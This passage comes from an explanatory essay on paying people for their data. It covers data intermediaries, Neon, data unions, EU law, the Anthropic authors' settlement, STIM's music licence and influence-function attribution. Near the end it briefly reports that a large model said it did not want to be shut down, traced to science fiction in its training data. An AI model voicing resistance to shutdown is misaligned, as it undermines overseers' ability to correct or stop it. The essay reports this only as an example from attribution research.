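Stray and colleagues expect that their feeds would reduce polarization more if a platform gave them to everybody, since politicians and journalists would then have a reason to post differently, but their experiment couldn't measure this. Persuasion could also have less effect across a society than in an experiment, because rival campaigns using the same methods would partly cancel each other out. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that a few months of treatment can't show what years of use have already done. The lack of a large effect in these studies is therefore good evidence against rapid control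 of individual minds, but much weaker evidence against a slow change in public life.

### Would paying users stop the steering?

Meta's ad system supports the case Lanier made in his TED talk for services funded by their users. As Wernerfelt and colleagues explain, every advertiser must tell Meta what result it wants, and the system then looks for the people most likely to produce it. This means the advertiser, as the paying customer, chooses the goal. If users paid instead, an extra hour of scrolling would bring in no ad revenue, and the company would have more reason to offer a feed people were glad to have paid for.

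But a subscription would not remove every reason to steer people. People cancel services they don't use, so the company would still want to hold their attention. It could also have political aims. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects they found on X depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, which a new source of income wouldn't necessarily change. The alternative feeds tested by Stray and colleagues suggest that an ad-funded company could already reduce polarization at little cost.

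If users were paid for their data, advertisers would still choose what their ads aim for. Payment might weaken targeting somewhat, since Gans expects a company that has to pay for data to use less of it. The Meta experiment gives an idea of how much difference this could make. Even when ads were no longer aimed at purchases at all, they kept more than three quarters of their power to win customers. The purchase reports saved a typical advertiser about $12 per extra customer, so the advertiser would still want the data if users received only part of that saving.

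Payment could even encourage steering. If you receive a share of the commission when a targeted ad leads to a sale, you and your MID both earn more when the ads work better. If Grossman is right that paid users would upload more, advertisers would also have more data to use.

None of these experiments changed who paid the platform, so they can't show whether subscriptions would produce better feeds. A direct test would randomly assign some users to a paid version of the same service and let the company design its feed to keep them subscribed.

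A MID would influence steering more by refusing to supply data than by collecting payments for it. It could withhold members' purchase records from advertisers, or supply data only to platforms that let members choose how their feeds work. Either policy could reduce steering without any payment, though members would again lose income by refusing to sell.

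## What happened when people were paid for their data

The idea of a company that bargains over people's data is much older than the MID. In 1997 the consultant John Hagel and the business professor Jeffrey Rayport predicted, in *The Coming Battle for Customer Information*, that consumers would start demanding something in return for information about themselves. They expected most people to leave the bargaining to businesses they called infomediaries, which, unlike a MID, would have customers rather than members. An infomediary would hold a customer's profile and sell merchants access to it on the customer's terms.

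AllAdvantage, which launched in 1999 and called itself an infomediary, paid people to surf the web. Members installed a bar that displayed ads while they browsed, and they earned 50 cents an hour up to a monthly limit, plus a smaller amount for the hours of anyone they recruited. More than 10 million people joined. Some ran programs that moved the mouse for them, so the company paid for browsing that nobody was doing. Klimes predicted the same flood of worthless data twenty years later. Online advertising slumped after the dot-com crash, and AllAdvantage closed in February 2001. At its hourly rate, a member would have needed 10,000 hours, more than the 8,760 in a year, to earn the $5,000 a year that Lanier's estimate implies for each person.

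### Selling data one person at a time

AI companies now pay much better than advertisers did. Neon, an app launched in September 2025, records its users' phone calls and sells the recordings to companies that train AI models. Gizmodo's *Neon, an App That Pays to Record Your Phone Calls* reports that Neon originally offered 30 cents a minute for a call with another Neon user and 15 cents a minute for a call with anyone else, up to $30 a day. The company promised "hundreds or even thousands of dollars per year", according to 9to5Mac's *Viral call recording app taken offline after exposing call recordings, transcripts, more*.

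At those rates, somebody could earn $5,000 a year by talking to other Neon users for 46 minutes every day, or to anyone else for an hour and a half. But few people can have earned that much. In March 2026, Neon announced that it had licensed more than 400,000 hours of audio to five AI labs and had made over 100,000 payments to users. If it had paid 30 cents a minute for all of that audio, it would have spent about $7.2 million, which is about $72 per payment, or enough to pay 1,440 people $5,000 each.

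Neon's first version lasted about a week. TechCrunch reporters found that almost anyone could access other users' phone numbers, recordings and transcripts, and the founder, Alex Kiam, shut down the servers. Aiello (2026) reports in *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* that Kiam admitted the company had never tested whether outsiders could break in. Some of the transcripts seemed to come from face-to-face conversations that users had recorded secretly. Paying by the minute gives users a reason to do this, and the people they record get nothing. Neon brought in security experts, reviewed its code line by line and relaunched in early November. It now records a conversation only when every participant is a user who has consented.

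Neon pools many people's data, finds buyers and passes on some of the money, as a MID would, but investors own it and its users have no vote on the rate. Gans had asked whether MIDs that emerged on their own would be more than new technology companies. Judging by Neon, they might not be. The breach also shows a risk in Lanier's plan, because if MIDs hold their members' data, as described in the yewknee post, each one becomes a target for thieves.

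Another startup, Conduit, is building a headband meant to let people command AI by thought. It offers people $50 for access to their brain activity (Wright, 2026, *This Startup Will Pay You $50 to Let AI Read Your Mind*). A person would need a hundred such payments a year to reach Lanier's figure of $5,000.

### Data unions and cooperatives

A data union is supposed to give people the bargaining power that Neon's users lack. *Data Unions*, a student note in the California Law Review, describes a union whose members would pool their data and elect its leaders, who would negotiate with platforms over how they may use the data. The note draws on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen to argue that the harm from data, like the value Rosenthal described, comes from combining many people's records.

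In one of its examples, US immigration agencies bought phone location data that game, weather and shopping apps had collected, and used it to find and arrest undocumented immigrants near the Mexican border. The database was useful because it recorded the movements of millions of people, most of whom had nothing to fear from it. A union could have banned such sales as a condition of access to the data.

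The note argues that unions should not pay their members at all. It argues, as Grossman does, that payment would encourage people to hand over more data and so weaken the control that the union exists to provide.

MIDATA, one of the longest-running cooperatives, made the same choice. It does not pay people for their data, and it puts any surplus back into the platform and research. Researchers in Switzerland founded it in 2015, and it lets people store copies of their health data and decide, study by study, whether medical researchers may use it. Members govern the cooperative, and an ethics committee reviews the research projects. MIDATA has the membership structure of a MID and real control over the data it holds, but its members receive no money from it towards the $5,000.

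European Union law recognises similar organisations. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, describes data cooperatives that can negotiate terms for the use of their members' data, which is close to the definition of a MID. The act treats these cooperatives as a type of data intermediary. Intermediaries must register with a national authority, may not use the data for their own purposes, and must keep the service in a separate legal entity from their other business. Lawmakers hoped this neutrality would lead people to trust intermediaries.

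Few organisations registered, and in May 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against 18 of the 27 member states for failing to set up the authorities the act required. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to make registration voluntary and to let an intermediary keep its service functionally separate without creating another company. These changes would make an intermediary cheaper to run but would not give it more to sell, because the act never obliged platforms to deal with intermediaries.

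A European MID would also be limited in what it could promise a buyer. EU law treats data protection rights as personal, so people can't sign them away, and anyone who consents to a use of their data can withdraw that consent later. This answers part of Grossman's objection to selling data, but it also makes the data worth less, since a company that trains a model on it can't be sure of keeping permission to use it.

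Rinehart was only partly right to be skeptical about how anyone would write laws to create MIDs. Europe wrote a law that recognises something very like them, but hardly any appeared.

### Authors, songwriters and hired workers

The largest payment for AI training data went to people who already had a legal right to refuse. Three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, for using their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without payment. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library. Courts can award up to $150,000 for each work a company deliberately infringes, so a trial could have ruined Anthropic. In September 2025 it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

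Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, before legal fees. Authors of most trade books would split the money equally with their publishers, leaving about $1,500 per book for the author. A writer with several eligible books might receive more than $5,000, but only once, while Lanier had in mind a yearly income. The settlement covered only books with a timely US copyright registration, so many of the writers whose work Anthropic had copied got nothing.

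Lawyers bargained for the authors as a group, as a MID would, and the amount shows how much leverage a group can have when the law supports its claim. But Anthropic paid because of how it had acquired the books. If it had bought every copy, under Alsup's reasoning it could have trained on them without paying the authors anything more. The case gives little support to the idea that companies owe people for what a model learns from them, and none to the idea that they owe people for a "like" or a shopping record.

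A Swedish licence comes closer to Lanier's scheme. In September 2025, STIM, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, introduced a collective licence for AI music. Companies that take the licence may train their models on the members' songs in return for fees and a share of their revenue. The first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users make songs with AI. The licence also requires software, made by Sureel, that is meant to identify which songs influenced each AI-generated one so that STIM can divide the money accordingly.

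STIM has nearly everything Lanier asked of a MID. Its licence doesn't guarantee any songwriter $5,000, because each songwriter's income will depend on how well the licensed services sell. The licence also relies on copyright. STIM can sell permission to copy a song because the songwriter can forbid a company to copy it. Copyright also covers most people's photos and posts, but they have usually licensed these to a platform by accepting its terms, and they have no copyright in the record of what they clicked.

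AI companies pay far more when they hire people to make new data. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with the labs, which need their professional judgment to teach the models and grade their answers. This is literally data as labor, but it is also ordinary contract work, and the pay reflects a scarce skill. It is therefore weak evidence of what a company would pay for the data everyone else produces.

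Robotics companies are hiring people with more common skills. Text from the internet can't teach a robot how hard to squeeze a sponge, so the companies want video filmed from the point of view of someone doing the task. *Robotics Is Coming for Workers' Data. It's Time for a National Response* (McCullough, Newman and Nguyen, 2026) describes people around the world filming themselves doing household chores, garment and construction workers in India recording their work, and DoorDash paying its couriers to submit videos of tasks. Some of the equipment also records hand movements through gloves or brainwaves through a headset.

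Pay may look good at first but often falls as more people sign up. McCullough and colleagues compare the work to other gig jobs, where workers complain of unpaid hours and of losing their accounts without explanation. Lanier and Weyl's account of monopsony would predict this. Some startups also collect footage through employers, and workers may find it hard to refuse when their factory has agreed to the filming.

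A few startups offer customers a free cleaning or a free meal from a private chef in exchange for letting a camera record the work in their homes. These customers make the same trade that Lanier objects to online. Meanwhile, the worker helps train a machine that might eventually do the job. That is not imminent, since robots are a cost-effective substitute in only 0.3 percent of job tasks, according to an Anthropic report cited by McCullough and colleagues. But a one-time wage is poor pay for someone whose recorded skill stays in use for years. A royalty, which Lanier has wanted since his 2013 example of the translator, would suit this case better, but none of the schemes McCullough and colleagues describe seems to offer one.

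### Lanier's argument about AI

Lanier has increasingly based his case on AI since the video. He was already arguing in the 2020 interview with Lanier and Balwit that paying people for their data would make algorithms and robots work better and protect people from losing out to them. He developed this argument in "There Is No A.I.", an essay The New Yorker published in April 2023. NAB Amplify, a site for the broadcasting industry, quotes its central claim: "Big-model AI is made of people". On this view, a model is a form of collaboration among everyone whose writing or pictures went into it, and people who treat it as an independent mind overlook those contributors.

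Lanier has often compared a language model to Wikipedia. On the podcast Beauty at Work, in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, he called AI "a version of the Wikipedia with a bunch of statistics added". He thinks no fact settles whether a model is a collaboration or a new kind of entity, and he recommends the first view for its practical benefits. For instance, he tells Microsoft's customers to ask a model what has worked for other people instead of treating it as an oracle, and says they get clearer answers. Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reports that Lanier qualified the comparison on StarTalk in June, saying that the people behind a model contributed much less voluntarily than Wikipedia's editors and are much less visible.

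You can accept this description without agreeing that anyone is owed money. Wikipedia's editors don't get paid, and a novelist doesn't owe royalties to every author they have read. Lanier also makes an argument about the economy if AI does more of the work. He considers a universal basic income unstable and would prefer an economy in which people earn from what they contribute to AI, according to the Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, which introduces a May 2026 interview. He told Beauty at Work that there will be "all these new jobs creating new kinds of data". When AI researchers tell him they already have all the data they need, he replies that they are assuming nobody will ever create anything new.

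The $400 an hour paid to lawyers supports Lanier's view that AI companies still want data that doesn't exist yet, which they clearly do. But they want it from particular people. If companies pay well for rare expertise, most people could be left with nothing to sell, and the falling pay for filmed chores suggests this is a real possibility.

Lanier concedes something similar about the proposal in his 2023 essay, which is to trace the most unique and influential contributors to a model's output and pay them. NAB Amplify quotes his admission that the system might not account for "the billions of people who have made ambient contributions". He hopes that unions, guilds and professional groups will bring in more people over time. This is a much smaller promise than the 2019 video's, which was that an ordinary family could expect up to $20,000 for its data.

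Another possible remedy is to outlaw the prediction of human behavior, which StarTalk's interview *Fixing the Internet with Jaron Lanier* lists among its topics alongside paying people for data. Such a ban would target manipulation directly, but it would also eliminate most of the advertising income from which the video proposed to pay people.

### Can anyone trace an AI's output?

Paying influential contributors requires a way to identify them. In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, summarised in UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), Lanier called for a "provenance calculation mechanism" that would explain a model's results by the relative influence of its inputs.

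The obvious way to measure a writer's influence on an answer is to train the model again without that writer's work and see how the answer changes. Training a large model costs many millions of dollars, so nobody can do this for each contributor. Researchers estimate the result instead, often with a method called influence functions. They start with the finished model and ask what would happen if one training passage *z* had counted slightly more. The estimated effect on an output is

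−∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L*(*z*) measures how badly the model predicts the passage, and its gradient ∇*L*(*z*) shows how changing each of the model's internal settings would change that error. *H* is a table of second derivatives describing how the settings interact during training, and *f* is the log-probability of the output. A positive result means the passage made the output more likely. For a model with billions of settings, *H* would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

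Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The results often made sense. When a large model answered that it did not want to be shut down, the influential passages included science fiction about machines that wished to survive. But influence was usually spread across many passages, and the model's answers did not seem to come from memorising a few. If that holds generally, splitting a fraction of a cent per answer among the contributors would leave each with almost nothing. Meaningful payments would require adding up estimates over billions of answers, which would compound small errors.

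Other methods are more accurate or much faster, but not both. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) predicted almost perfectly how small models would change when the researchers removed some of the training data. But the method has to work back through the training run for each output it explains, which would be far too expensive for a popular chatbot. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes seconds to search trillions of words of training data for phrases that exactly match a model's answer. A match shows where the phrase appears in the data, but the model may have learned it from another source or put it together itself.

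Even a perfect estimate would not settle who deserves the money. Suppose ten people posted the same repair tip and a model repeats it. Testing the effect of removing each post separately would give none of them credit, because the model could still learn the tip from the other nine, even though it would not know the tip without the ten posts together. The Shapley value would divide the credit among them, but it requires far more computation. The calculation also identifies only the document, and its author may have used a false name or copied the tip from someone else. Only the developer usually has the complete training data, so a MID would have to trust the company's figures or win the right to inspect them.

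Tracing is easier in a field such as music, where a society like STIM already knows who wrote each song and a licence can require the company to cooperate. It also doesn't have to be exact. Royalty societies have long divided some of their income using samples and rules of thumb, and their members accept the results because the alternative is to collect nothing. A rough ranking of influential contributors might likewise be good enough for Lanier's 2023 proposal, but it would not be enough to work out how much somebody's mouse movements contributed to a model.
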